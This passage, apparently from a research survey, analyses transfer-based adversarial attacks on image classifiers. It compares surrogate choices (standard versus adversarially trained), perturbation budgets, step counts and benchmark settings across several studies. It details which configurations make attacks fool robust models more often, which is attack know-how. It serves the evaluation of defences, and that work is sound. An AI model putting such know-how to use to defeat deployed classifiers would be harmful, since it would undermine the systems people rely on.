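| VMI-FGSM | 31.9 | 47.0 | 54.5 | 53.5 | 41.9 |
| LTP | 53.5 | 69.7 | 98.4 | 94.1 | 41.1 |
| MEF | 68.4 | 80.8 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 47.6 |
| DRA | 75.3 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 86.4 | 70.8 |
| OPS | 90.6 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.3 | 60.9 |

LTP trains a second network to generate perturbations, DRA retrains the surrogate before the attack, and OPS averages gradients over many altered versions of both the picture and the surrogate. With the same surrogate and budget, OPS fools the ViT on 90.6% of the pictures, more than six times as many as MI-FGSM. A standard transformer is hard to fool only with attacks that transfer poorly. OPS's success rates are nearly as high on transformers as on convolutional networks, so standard transformers will soon be of little use for ranking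 the strongest attacks.

LTP does 39 points better than MI-FGSM on ViT and 66 points better on Swin, but only half a point better on the adversarially trained network. Finding perturbations that transfer to another architecture is evidently a different problem from overcoming adversarial training. DRA and OPS improve on both types of network, so one attack can make progress on both problems, but success on transformers alone is no evidence that an attack can overcome adversarial training.

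All ten transformer attacks that Wang and colleagues computed on a ViT fool VGG-16 more often than they fool PiT, even though PiT is a transformer like the surrogate. TGR, for example, fools VGG-16 80.3% of the time and PiT 61.3%. VGG-16 seems easy to fool from almost any surrogate. Each entry in a transformer column therefore depends both on how closely the victim resembles the surrogate and on how easily perturbations from other models fool the victim.

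Mahmood and colleagues tested whether poor transfer between two networks could serve as a defence. Their system classified each picture with either ViT-L/16 or BiT-152, chosen at random. An attack on the transformer alone would fool it every time but would fool BiT-152 only 26.3% of the time, for an average of about 63%. Their attack, SAGA, follows a weighted sum of both networks' gradients and multiplies the transformer's part by its attention map. It succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet. Most pictures therefore have perturbations that fool both networks, even though an attack on one usually doesn't find them.

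The pair did better against RayS, a query attack that uses only predicted labels, and its robust accuracy on ImageNet rose by 32.1 points. But choosing a network at random also gives the attacker inconsistent answers, so part of this gain may come from disrupting the attacker's search. Low transfer can make attacks harder, but it does not eliminate adversarial examples.

A high success rate on standard transformers is good evidence that an attack works across architectures, which matters to an attacker who does not know what network a system uses. However, it gives little indication of whether the attack would work on systems with adversarial training.

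## How the attacker's own model changes the result

Most of the low success rates on robust networks described so far came from attacks computed on standard surrogate models. An attacker can instead use an adversarially trained surrogate, and RobustBench offers dozens for download. With such a surrogate, strong attacks succeed several times as often against robust victims, and in some cases more than ten times as often. They usually succeed much less often against standard victims, although studies disagree on this. A low transfer success rate may therefore mean only that the surrogate was a poor match for the victim.

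### Robust and non-robust features

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, explain the mismatch by the features that networks use. A feature is a number that the network computes from a picture to describe how strongly some pattern appears in it. The last layer of a classifier typically adds up its features φₖ with weights wₖ to get the score for a label, so the score and its gradient are:

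s(x) = Σₖ wₖ · φₖ(x), ∇s(x) = Σₖ wₖ · ∇φₖ(x)

A feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can change it a lot, and robust otherwise. Standard training encourages a network to use any feature that helps predict the label, so the network can rely on both kinds. Adversarial training penalizes reliance on features that an attacker can easily change, so the resulting network should rely mainly on robust ones.

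Non-robust features have large gradients ∇φₖ, so they tend to dominate the gradient of a standard surrogate, and the attack uses most of its budget to change them. This works on a standard victim that uses some of the same features, but a robust victim gives them little weight, so its output hardly changes. An attack on a robust surrogate has to change robust features, which both robust and standard victims use. A small budget changes these features only slightly, so the attack may not change a standard victim's prediction. A larger budget should make it more effective.

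Djilani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of each surrogate and each victim on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The gradients of robust victims were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of standard surrogates, even when the robust surrogate had a very different architecture and size from the victim. A perturbation that follows the surrogate's gradient therefore raises a robust victim's loss more if the surrogate is also robust.

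### Nine attacks and 181 models

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested the effect of the surrogate. They collected 190 public classifiers and kept the 181 that worked with all nine of their attacks, using 18 as surrogates and 163 as victims. The victims were 12 standard and 66 robust models for CIFAR-10, and 68 standard and 17 robust models for ImageNet. The robust models came from RobustBench, as did the perturbation budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

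The standard surrogates were the networks named in each attack's original paper, or a default set if the paper named none. The robust surrogates were the worst, median and best robust models for each dataset, ranked by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack. The table shows how many percentage points each attack raised the robust victims' average error above its level on clean pictures.

| Attack | ImageNet, standard surrogate | ImageNet, median robust surrogate | CIFAR-10, standard surrogate | CIFAR-10, median robust surrogate |
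|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNI-FGSM | 1.67 | 8.07 | 3.40 | 17.19 |
| PGN | 1.88 | 7.66 | 3.74 | 16.02 |
| ADMIX | 2.15 | 7.61 | 4.25 | 15.56 |
| OPS | 3.67 | 6.77 | 4.61 | 10.12 |
| AutoAttack | 0.92 | 4.75 | 1.59 | 12.77 |
| LGV | 1.94 | 2.54 | 3.06 | 6.37 |
| CDTP | 0.70 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.65 |
| BIA | 0.95 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| SSAH | 1.46 | −0.15 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Mean | 1.70 | 4.22 | 2.54 | 9.00 |

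AutoAttack is a transfer attack here, computed on the surrogate. PGN searches for flat regions of the loss, and CDTP and BIA train a perturbation generator.

On both datasets, VNI-FGSM adds about five times as much error with the median robust surrogate as with the standard ones. The weakest attacks gain little or nothing from robust surrogates, and BIA and SSAH do worse on ImageNet. OPS is the best attack on robust victims when the surrogates are standard, but with the median robust surrogate it comes fourth on ImageNet and fifth on CIFAR-10, so a researcher who used only standard surrogates would pick the wrong attack for testing a robust network.

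The effect reverses on standard victims, where standard surrogates produce stronger attacks than robust ones. On ImageNet, the nine attacks add an average of 33.21 points of error with standard surrogates and 8.16 points with the median robust surrogate. On CIFAR-10, they add 71.43 points with standard surrogates and at most 22.23 points with a robust one.

LGV is an exception, because it still adds 89.50 points to the error of standard CIFAR-10 victims when it starts from the most robust surrogate. Before attacking, LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, and Fenaux and his co-authors suspect that this destroys the surrogate's robustness. The *RobustBlack* experiments support this, because Djilani and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ten networks that LGV had produced from a robust surrogate and found that all ten had a robust accuracy of 0%, so the LGV attack was in effect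 using non-robust networks. Ten networks that GHOST had derived from the same surrogate averaged 51.54%.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations, which used only standard surrogates, understated the strength of transfer attacks by a factor of up to 3.73. This figure compares the attacker's best options against robust CIFAR-10 models, OPS from standard surrogates (4.61 points of added error) and VNI-FGSM from the median robust surrogate (17.19 points). The corresponding factor for ImageNet is 2.15. Individual attacks can gain more from a robust surrogate. For example, AutoAttack's added error on CIFAR-10 rises eightfold. Robust networks still remain fairly accurate, since the robust CIFAR-10 victims classify 70.5% of the images correctly under the strongest of these attacks.

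Once a surrogate is adversarially trained, how robust it is seems to matter little. Fenaux's team ranked the remaining robust CIFAR-10 models, picked one from each tenth of the ranking and used each pick to attack all the other models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robust accuracy and its success lay between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that robustness is not a significant factor, but ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

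### What the attacker has to know

If the best surrogate depends on how the victim was trained, the attacker would like to know the victim's training, and the defender might want to hide it. Fenaux and colleagues model this as a game. The defender deploys either a standard or a robust model, and the attacker computes the attack on either a standard or a robust surrogate, without knowing the other's choice. The attacker wants the victim's error rate on the attacked pictures to be high, and the defender wants it to be low. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, with the median robust surrogate, the error rates in percent are:

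| | Standard victim | Robust victim |
|---|---|---|
| Standard surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Robust surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

No pair of fixed choices by the defender and attacker is stable. If the defender always deploys a robust model, the attacker does best with a robust surrogate, which gives an error of 36.41%. The defender could then lower the error to 34.84% by switching to a standard model. The attacker would respond with a standard surrogate, raising the error to 58.16%, and the defender would return to the robust model.

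The game therefore has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options. Let q be the probability that the defender deploys a standard model. The attacker is indifferent if:

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 6.40 / 29.72, or about 21.5%. If p is the probability that the attacker uses a standard surrogate, the defender is indifferent if:

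58.16p + 34.84(1 − p) = 30.01p + 36.41(1 − p)

This gives p = 1.57 / 29.72, or about 5.3%. With these probabilities, the expected error is 36.07%.

A defender who must announce the choice of model in advance does best to choose a robust one. The attacker then uses a robust surrogate, and the error is 36.41%, which is 0.34 points higher than if the defender kept the choice secret. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both datasets and found that announcing the choice raised the error in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker may also choose among the attacks, the increase is 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10, where both sides always choose a robust model.

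They take this as evidence that transparency about defences can harm security. The harm is very small, and for VNI-FGSM it depends on counting errors that the attack did not cause. The robust ImageNet models misclassify 28.34% of the clean pictures and the standard ones 24.22%. With those errors subtracted, the robust victim does better against both surrogates. A standard surrogate adds 1.67 points of error for the robust victim and 33.94 for the standard one, while a robust surrogate adds 8.07 and 10.62. The defender then has no reason to deploy a standard model. A defender may well care about clean errors too, but then the advantage of mixing comes from the standard model's better accuracy on clean pictures. The game also leaves out an obvious option for the attacker, combining standard and robust surrogates in one attack.

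The table of error rates shows more clearly than the equilibrium what an attacker needs to know. An attacker who wrongly uses a standard surrogate against a robust ImageNet model loses 6.40 points, and one who wrongly uses a robust surrogate against a standard model loses 23.32. To avoid both mistakes, the attacker only needs to know whether the victim was adversarially trained, not its architecture or the details of its defence. However, the surrogates and victims in these tests were all trained on the same dataset, so the attacker still needs similar training data.

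### The same architecture with and without adversarial training

The standard and robust surrogates of Fenaux and colleagues often had different architectures, so adversarial training may not fully explain the difference between them. In the third *RobustBlack* experiment, Djilani and colleagues avoided this problem for single-surrogate attacks by computing them on a standard and an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2, with a budget of 4/255. The victims were a standard ResNet-50 and four robust models from their earlier experiments. The table shows success rates in percent for three of the victims, with results from standard surrogates before the slash and from robust surrogates after it.

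| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-18 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.62 / 15.96 | 0.98 / 12.44 | 0.51 / 8.94 |
| TI-FGSM | 41.50 / 8.48 | 2.04 / 12.39 | 1.22 / 6.78 |
| GHOST | 49.36 / 17.95 | 1.13 / 14.15 | 0.53 / 8.16 |
| LGV | 87.39 / 81.34 | 2.17 / 2.78 | 1.10 / 1.57 |
| BASES | 81.08 / 17.94 | 2.36 / 11.95 | 1.26 / 12.55 |
| TREMBA | 89.56 / 67.54 | 4.06 / 10.58 | 1.25 / 4.40 |

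Averaged over eleven attacks, switching to robust surrogates lowered the success rate on the standard ResNet-50 by 35.19 points and raised it on the four robust models by 6.42 points. The gain on the robust models started from success rates near zero. For example, MI-FGSM's success rate on the Swin-L rose from 0.51% to 8.94%, which is about a third of AutoAttack's rate with full access to the network and slightly more than Square's rate from querying it.

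BASES, the query attack that weights several surrogates, has the highest rate on the Swin-L. Its rate rose from 1.26% with standard surrogates to 12.55% with robust ones, but part of that rise may come from one robust surrogate's similarity to the victim. That surrogate was a Swin-B that the victim's developers had trained with similar methods, while the standard surrogates were ten mixed networks. The MI-FGSM result is better evidence for the effect of adversarial training, because its only surrogate was a convolutional network.

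The choice of surrogate also changes which defence looks best. When the surrogates were standard networks, every attack fooled the mixed model more often than the plain Swin-L. With robust surrogates, MI-FGSM fooled the mixed model on 7.59% of the pictures and the plain Swin-L on 8.94%, and most of the other attacks showed the same reversal. Half of the mixed model is a standard network, and that half is probably a weakness only against perturbations from standard networks.

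Djilani and colleagues doubt that robust surrogates are a good general strategy, because even the best attack fools the Swin-L on only one picture in eight and the same surrogates do badly on standard victims. That is fair for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim. For measuring a defence's strength, though, only the highest lower bound matters, and for the large robust models that bound now comes from robust surrogates.

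### Robust surrogates against standard victims

The two studies agree that robust surrogates are a poor choice against standard victims, but Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Defense That Attacks*. They trained 36 architectures adversarially on ImageNet and took the standard versions from a public collection. For the transfer test, they used both versions of four small networks as surrogates and both versions of eight larger networks as victims. They attacked 2,000 pictures with a budget of 16/255, using MIG, which combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the picture. The table gives average results in percent. The last column is the victims' accuracy on clean pictures minus their accuracy under attack.

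| Surrogate | Victim | Accuracy under attack | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 32.88 | 45.4 |
| Robust | Standard | 26.58 | 51.7 |
| Standard | Robust | 48.09 | 16.2 |
| Robust | Robust | 13.16 | 51.2 |

On robust victims, this agrees with the other two studies. On standard victims, the robust surrogates do 6.3 points better than the standard ones, and they do better in 27 of the 32 surrogate-victim pairs. Three of the five exceptions are attacks on a larger relative of the surrogate, for example from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201. Awad and colleagues stress that robust models are especially vulnerable to each other, since their accuracy falls to 13.16%. But robust victims also start from a lower accuracy (64.3%, compared with 78.3% for standard victims), and the robust surrogates raise both groups' error by about the same number of points.

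The designs differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. The last two rows give the average change in percentage points when a robust surrogate replaces a standard one.

| | Fenaux and colleagues (ImageNet) | Djilani and colleagues | Awad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | 4/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
| Attacks | 9 | 11 | 1 |
| Robust surrogates | RobustBench models | Mainly a WideResNet-101-2 from RobustBench | Four small networks, trained at 2/255 |
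| Change on standard victims | −25.1 | −35.2 | +6.3 |
| Change on robust victims | +2.5 | +6.4 | +34.9 |

The most likely explanation is that the robust surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* are only slightly robust. The paper trained them with a budget of 2/255, and a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255 reduces their accuracy to between 7.5% and 13.6%. GHOST's variants of the WideResNet-101-2 still classified about half of all images correctly under AutoAttack, a stronger attack.

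Springer and colleagues had already found that slight robustness makes a surrogate better against standard victims, but too much makes it worse. They used a series of ResNet-50 networks trained against PGD with different limits on the overall (Euclidean) size of the perturbation. They used each one to compute targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with 300 steps and a budget of 16/255 per colour value. The table shows the percentage of attacks that made each of four victims without adversarial training give the chosen wrong label. CLIP is a transformer-based model trained to match pictures with captions.

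| Training limit of the surrogate | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 40.0 | 43.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 55.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

Against convolutional victims, the success rate peaked at a limit of about 0.1 and kept falling as the limit rose beyond 1. Attacks on the two transformers worked best with a somewhat more robust surrogate. Against adversarially trained victims, the success rate rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. Springer and his co-authors suggest that a slightly robust network uses features that overlap with those of every standard network they tested, while a very robust one doesn't use many of the non-robust features that standard victims depend on.

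Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the peak as a trade-off between the surrogate's smoothness and how similar its gradients are to the victim's. In a smooth model, the gradient changes little from one step to the next, so the attack is less likely to follow details that exist only in the surrogate. In their account, a little adversarial training adds enough smoothness to outweigh the loss of similarity, but with more training the loss outweighs the gain.

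The perturbation budget probably matters too. At 4/255, an attack often fails on a strongly robust surrogate itself, so there are fewer successful examples to transfer. Even with full access to the best robust ImageNet models, AutoAttack fools them on only about a quarter of the pictures. Awad and colleagues used eight times the budget their surrogates were trained on, enough to change robust features considerably. Springer's experiments show that the degree of robustness matters at a fixed budget, but none of these studies varied both, so we cannot say how much each contributes.

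Some evidence does not fully fit this explanation. In the ImageNet tests of Fenaux and colleagues, the least robust of the three robust surrogates added 5.36 points to the error of standard victims, less than the surrogate of median robustness (8.16) or the most robust one (7.75). However, the three may also differ in architecture, and even the least robust one may lie well past the peak. In the comparison by Awad and colleagues, the standard and adversarially trained networks also differed in their training recipes, which could account for part of the 6.3-point gap.

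Awad and his co-authors warn that adversarial training could make models as a whole less safe, because every published robust model gives attackers a better surrogate. The other studies support part of this warning. Public robust models do help attackers fool other robust models, and Djilani and colleagues found that none of the top 20 ImageNet defences in RobustBench accounted for this risk. But *Defense That Attacks* used perturbations of 16/255 against models trained at only 2/255. At 4/255, the strongest attack tested by Fenaux and colleagues added about 8 points of error to robust ImageNet models when it used the median robust surrogate, and about 34 points to standard models when it used standard surrogates. An operator is therefore still better off with a robust model at this budget.

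### A surrogate fitted to the data

An attacker can also change the surrogate's gradients without adversarial training, as in the distribution-relevant attack (DRA). *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) bases the attack on the observation that different models tend to agree on pictures that resemble the training data and to fail on pictures that don't. A perturbation that makes a picture of a cat less typical of cat pictures should therefore confuse many models at once.

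Let p_D(x | y) be the probability density of pictures with label y in the real data, and p_θ(y | x) the probability that the surrogate gives to label y. An ordinary untargeted attack moves against the gradient of the surrogate's log probability:

x′ = x − η · ∇ₓ log p_θ(y | x)

where η is the step size. To make the picture less typical of its class, the attack should move against ∇ₓ log p_D(x | y) instead. Some image generators use this second gradient in the opposite direction. They start from an arbitrary picture and repeat the following step, called Langevin dynamics, until the picture looks like a member of class y:

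xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + α · ∇ₓ log p_D(xₜ₋₁ | y) + √(2α) · noise

Nobody knows p_D, but such generators learn to estimate its gradient from examples. Zhu et al. use this idea to fine-tune the surrogate. They keep the usual classification loss and add a penalty for the distance between the surrogate's gradient and the data gradient, to align the two. Any ordinary gradient attack on the fine-tuned surrogate then approximates the generator's procedure in reverse.

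The resulting perturbations look different from ordinary adversarial noise. In a targeted attack from "tree frog" to "corn" with a budget of 32/255, corn-like patterns appear on the frog. Awad and colleagues saw something similar in robust networks. When they mapped which pixels influenced a DenseNet-121's output for a picture of an ostrich, the robust version relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background. DRA may therefore give the surrogate some of the same useful gradients as adversarial training, although neither paper tests this directly.

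In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, which uses a budget of 16/255, DRA has the highest success rate on the adversarially trained network, 70.8%. OPS comes second, and the other untargeted attacks all score between 38% and 51%. By default, the benchmark combines methods of DRA's type with the update rule of MI-FGSM, which scores 40.6% on its own. Most of DRA's 30-point lead over MI-FGSM should therefore come from the fine-tuned surrogate.

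DRA does this without giving up success on standard models. It fools VGG-16 on 96.8% of the pictures, and on both VGG-16 and ViT it does far better than MI-FGSM from the ordinary ResNet-50. Like Springer's slightly robust networks, it shows that at a large budget one surrogate can work well against both standard and robust victims. It is unclear whether this holds at 4/255, because the benchmark uses only the larger budget. The benchmark also does not include MI-FGSM computed on a downloaded robust network, so it cannot show whether DRA's fine-tuning beats this far simpler option.

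## Attack settings and fair comparison between attacks

The same attack at the same perturbation budget can have very different success rates in different papers. The table gives success rates, in percent, from three papers that computed a plain iterated attack and MI-FGSM on a standard ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255: the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) and *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

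| Attack and victim | Wang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterated attack, Inception v3 | 17.7 | 12.2 | 43.6 |
| MI-FGSM, Inception v3 | 37.4 | 27.6 | 55.8 |
| Plain iterated attack, ViT | 7.5 | 2.3 | 21.2 |
| MI-FGSM, ViT | 14.5 | 6.2 | 31.4 |

On both victim models, the plain attack in the last column beats MI-FGSM in the other two columns. A researcher who tested a new attack under one paper's settings and compared it with a baseline figure from another paper could easily conclude that the new attack was better when it wasn't.

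The choice of images probably explains only part of this. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their tests on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, the success rates hardly changed and the attacks ranked the same. Errors on clean images account for about five points of the ViT figures in the last column. Much of the remaining difference must come from the settings, the trained weights and the code.

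### What each budget allows

Most papers use a budget of 16/255, 8/255 or 4/255. For a mid-grey pixel value of 128, these allow any value from 112 to 144, from 120 to 136, or from 124 to 132. One way to express the effect on the whole picture is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the perturbation is fainter:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

Here r is the root-mean-square change over all colour values. It cannot exceed the budget, so each budget guarantees a minimum PSNR.

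| Budget | Largest change, as a share of the scale | Possible values for each colour value | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 9 | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 17 | 30.1 dB |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 33 | 24.0 dB |

Li and colleagues chose 8/255 to keep the perturbations almost imperceptible. At 16/255, a perturbation can push neighbouring pixels 32 intensity levels apart, which often shows as grain or blotches in smooth areas such as sky.

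A larger budget raises the success rate of nearly every attack. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the Square attack's success rate rose from 31% at a budget of 1/255 to 100% at 32/255. Most transfer attacks improved at about the same rate as the budget grew, so their ranking stayed roughly the same. However, FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA did very well with large budgets, and their success rates fell more than the others' with small ones. FIA and NAA suppress the internal features that matter most for the true label, while DRA and IAA change the surrogate so that its gradients lead away from images typical of the true class.

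Zheng and his co-authors illustrate the difference with a photograph of a dam. At a budget of 0.01, about 2.6/255, LGV changed the victim network's prediction to "groyne", a similar-looking structure, while the network still recognised the dam under the four exceptions. At 0.04, about 10/255, these four attacks drew the network's attention away from the dam to other parts of the picture. Patterns with a recognisable meaning apparently need a larger budget than irregular noise. A test at 16/255 alone therefore shows these four attacks at their best, and the ranking may not hold at the 4/255 that RobustBench uses.

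Yu and colleagues found that the IR attack, which penalises interactions between parts of the perturbation, oddly transferred better to convolutional networks at 16/255 than at the larger budget of 32/255. Zhao and colleagues found that, for attacks that train a generator, the training budget also substantially affected transfer, although papers normally leave it at a default of 10/255.

### Equal budgets and unequal visibility

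An attack may transfer better just because it changes the image more, as Petrov and Hospedales (2019) warned in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. A fixed budget only partly prevents this, because it limits how much each colour value can change but not how many values change or what pattern the changes form.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether attacks with the same budget are equally hard to see. They used PSNR and four other measures: SSIM compares local structure, ΔE compares perceived colour, LPIPS compares the internal features of a neural network, and FID compares whole sets of pictures. Almost all the transfer attacks were more visible than plain PGD by all five measures. The attacks also differed strongly from one another on these measures and in a study with human viewers. A classifier could identify which attack had produced the pictures.

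It is less clear that the extra visibility causes the extra transfer. Dong and colleagues mentioned larger perturbations as a possible reason why momentum works, but Yu and colleagues found little correlation between an attack's success on other models and the Euclidean size of its perturbation. Size alone therefore probably doesn't explain the transfer, though a smoother or more structured perturbation of the same size could be both easier to see and more likely to transfer.

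If the budget is meant to keep the attack hidden, a fairer test would set each attack's budget so that all the attacks are equally visible, and then compare success rates. None of the benchmarks described here does this. Zhao and colleagues recommend at least reporting several measures of visibility next to the success rate.

### Number and size of steps

The usual ten steps suit some attacks better than others. Zheng and colleagues varied the number of steps while keeping the budget and step size fixed. Most attacks improved until about 50 steps and then levelled off, but MI-FGSM and several other momentum attacks, including VMI-FGSM, did best with ten steps and got worse with more. Zhao and colleagues saw the same decline in all three momentum attacks they tested, while other kinds of attack had not converged after the few steps that papers usually allow. A ten-step test, such as the one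 Wang and his co-authors use, therefore measures momentum attacks at their best and many other attacks before they have converged.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that momentum accumulates too much past gradient over a long run. When they gradually reduced the step size or reset the momentum to zero every few steps, the 50-step attacks came close to or exceeded the ten-step results. The decline thus comes from a poor match between step size and number of steps.

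Step size also determines how freely the attack can move within the allowed range. With ten steps of 1.6/255, a colour value that has one step reversed can change by at most 12.8/255, short of the 16/255 budget. Li and colleagues take 100 steps of 1/255 within a budget of 8/255, enough to cross the full range from -8/255 to +8/255 six times. Under the ten-step setting, an attack that reverses direction frequently tends to fall much further short of the budget.

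Zhao et al. recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps. This would show whether an attack had a lower success rate because its idea was worse or because the experimenter ran it for the wrong number of steps.

### A comparison at equal gradient cost

Most of the work in an iterated attack goes into computing gradients. If an attack takes T steps, averages the gradient over N altered copies of the picture at each step, and uses M surrogate models, then:

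gradients per picture = T · N · M

Many newer attacks use a large N. VT, the variance-tuning method behind VMI-FGSM, adds random noise to the image and computes about 20 gradients per step, while the original DI attack (DI-FGSM) computes one. Zhao and colleagues ran both from Inception v3 against ResNet-50. The last column gives the amount of computation for a run of ten steps.

| Attack | Copies per step | Success rate | Gradients in ten steps |
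|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 65.38% | 10 |
| VT | 20 | 68.62% | 200 |
| DI | 20 | 76.46% | 200 |

Papers usually compare the first two rows, where VT scores 3.24 points higher than DI but uses 20 times as much compute. Averaging DI over 20 copies equalizes the compute and requires no new idea. It raises DI's score by 11.08 points, more than three times VT's apparent lead, and puts DI 7.84 points ahead.

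The result applies to the core technique of each attack, because Zhao and his co-authors removed extras such as momentum. VT might do better with momentum, which was part of its original version. Even when all attacks compute the same number of gradients, those gradients can be divided between steps and copies in different ways, and the best division may differ between attacks.

DI and TI, two of the oldest attacks of this kind, also did best when Zhao and colleagues compared five such attacks using the same number of copies for each. Admix, the newest, did badly. Zhao and colleagues explain the ranking by how much each method changes the surrogate's score for its top label: 0.23 for DI, 0.0017 for TI and −0.035 for Admix. The ranking is better supported than this explanation, which is not very convincing. Admix changes the score about 20 times as much as TI does, though in the opposite direction,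 and DI and TI perform similarly even though their values differ by a factor of more than 100.

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They examined VT, IR and TAIG, which averages gradients along a path between two pictures. For each attack, they built a baseline that kept the random changes to the picture and the number of gradients but dropped the attack's distinctive idea. Each baseline beat the attack it was based on. The reported improvements may therefore come mainly from averaging over altered pictures.

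Counting gradients per picture still leaves out work done beforehand. DRA and LGV train the surrogate further before the attack starts, and generator attacks train a whole extra network but then need only one pass per picture. If the preparation costs F, the total for n pictures is:

total cost = F + n · (cost per picture)

An attack that trains a generator can require the most compute of any attack for 1,000 test images and the least for ten million, because the generator is trained only once. A fair report would give both the training compute and the compute per image.

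### Weights, code and image files

An architecture such as ResNet-50 can have several sets of trained weights. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, a widely used software library, has replaced its ResNet weights with newer ones that were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. They recommend the new weights. Using them makes the test more current, but the results can't be compared with those in older papers, so a new attack and its baselines have to run on the same weights.

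Attack names are also unreliable. The TI attack has two versions, one that shifts the picture and an approximation that blurs the gradient and needs less computation. Yu and colleagues describe TI as gradient blurring and measured 31.2% on VGG-16 from ResNet-50, against 40.9% for plain PGD. Zhao and colleagues give a formula that shifts the picture and measured 96.1% on the related VGG-19, against 72.7% for PGD. They also averaged over several copies, so the version is not the only difference, but Li and colleagues likewise found that shifting the picture works better. The name "PI-FGSM" is even less reliable, because it refers to two unrelated methods, a momentum attack in the benchmark by Li and colleagues and a patch-based attack in the one by Wang and colleagues.

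The two versions of TI also help with a question left over from the Inception defences, which is whether blurring or shifting gets perturbations past a cleaning defence. In Wang's benchmark, the blurring version clearly beat DIM against DiffPure. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the shifting version tied with DI at 16.1%. These results fit the suspicion that the blurring is responsible.

Preprocessing also matters. Many classifiers resize and crop a picture before classifying it, but Li and colleagues found that attack papers often fed pictures directly into the victim model or only resized them. For ResNet-50, standard preprocessing enlarges the picture to 256×256 pixels and keeps the central 224×224. This discards about 23% of the picture's area, including any perturbation there, and interpolation slightly changes the rest.

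Restoring the normal preprocessing raised the victims' average accuracy under I-FGSM from 86.16% to 87.79%. All the victims had classified the original pictures correctly, so the attack's success rate fell from 13.84% to 12.21%. This drop of 1.63 points is almost an eighth of the attack's successes, and it is as large as many of the improvements of one attack over another.

The last detail is the file format. Attack code works with decimal pixel values, but common image files store only whole numbers. Petrov and Hospedales noted that rounding can undo an attack, so that even the surrogate classifies the image correctly again. Rounding moves each value by at most half a step, which is about 3% of a 16/255 budget and 12.5% of a 4/255 budget.

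Attack steps of 1/255 or 2/255 keep whole-number pixel values (on the 0 to 255 scale) whole, while steps of 1.6/255 do not. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as PNG or JPG files before testing them. PNG is better for a controlled comparison because it preserves whole-number values exactly. JPG compression discards detail, which can weaken a perturbation and move values outside the budget.

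### TA-Bench and a common base for attacks

TA-Bench, a 2023 benchmark by Li and colleagues, was one of the first careful audits of these settings. It covers more than 30 attacks and 25 models. Ten models serve as both surrogates and victims, and the other 15 serve only as victims in a final check. The benchmark uses 5,000 ImageNet images that every victim classifies correctly.

Most papers add a new idea to I-FGSM or MI-FGSM and report the gain. Li et al. suspected that known tricks might bring the same gain, so they first searched for the strongest combination of those tricks. They combined ways of altering the image (noise, resizing, shifting, scaling, mixing in other images, and dropping patches of the perturbation) with different update rules. Each attack used only one altered copy per step, so that no combination had the advantage of computing more gradients.

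The best combination used noise, dropped patches, resizing, shifting and a momentum rule. Averaged over all ten surrogates, it reduced the victims' accuracy to 42.42%, compared with 91.58% for I-FGSM. The three candidate momentum rules gave results within 0.04 points of each other. Adding scaling raised the victims' accuracy slightly, to 43.12%, and adding Admix raised it further, to 44.11%, even though both tricks strengthen a simple attack.

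Li and his co-authors then tested adding other methods to this combination. The table shows the average success rates, in percent, of attacks from a ResNet-50 surrogate against the nine other models, converted from the accuracies in the paper. RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate, and MoreBayesian samples many versions of the surrogate's weights.

| Added method | On top of I-FGSM | On top of the best combination |
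|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 64.3 |
| LGV | 25.2 | 68.2 |
| SGM | 27.4 | 68.0 |
| NAA | 29.7 | 62.0 |
| FIA | 31.5 | 61.8 |
| MoreBayesian | 36.6 | 72.9 |
| DRA | 51.5 | 48.9 |
| RFA | 52.5 | 57.0 |

With I-FGSM as the base attack, every added method helps, and RFA looks best, followed by DRA. With the stronger base, only LGV, SGM and MoreBayesian still help, while RFA and DRA do worse than no added method. DRA's success rate is even lower than with I-FGSM, perhaps because its fine-tuned surrogate performs poorly on heavily altered images. LGV rises from last among the added methods with I-FGSM to second with the stronger base.

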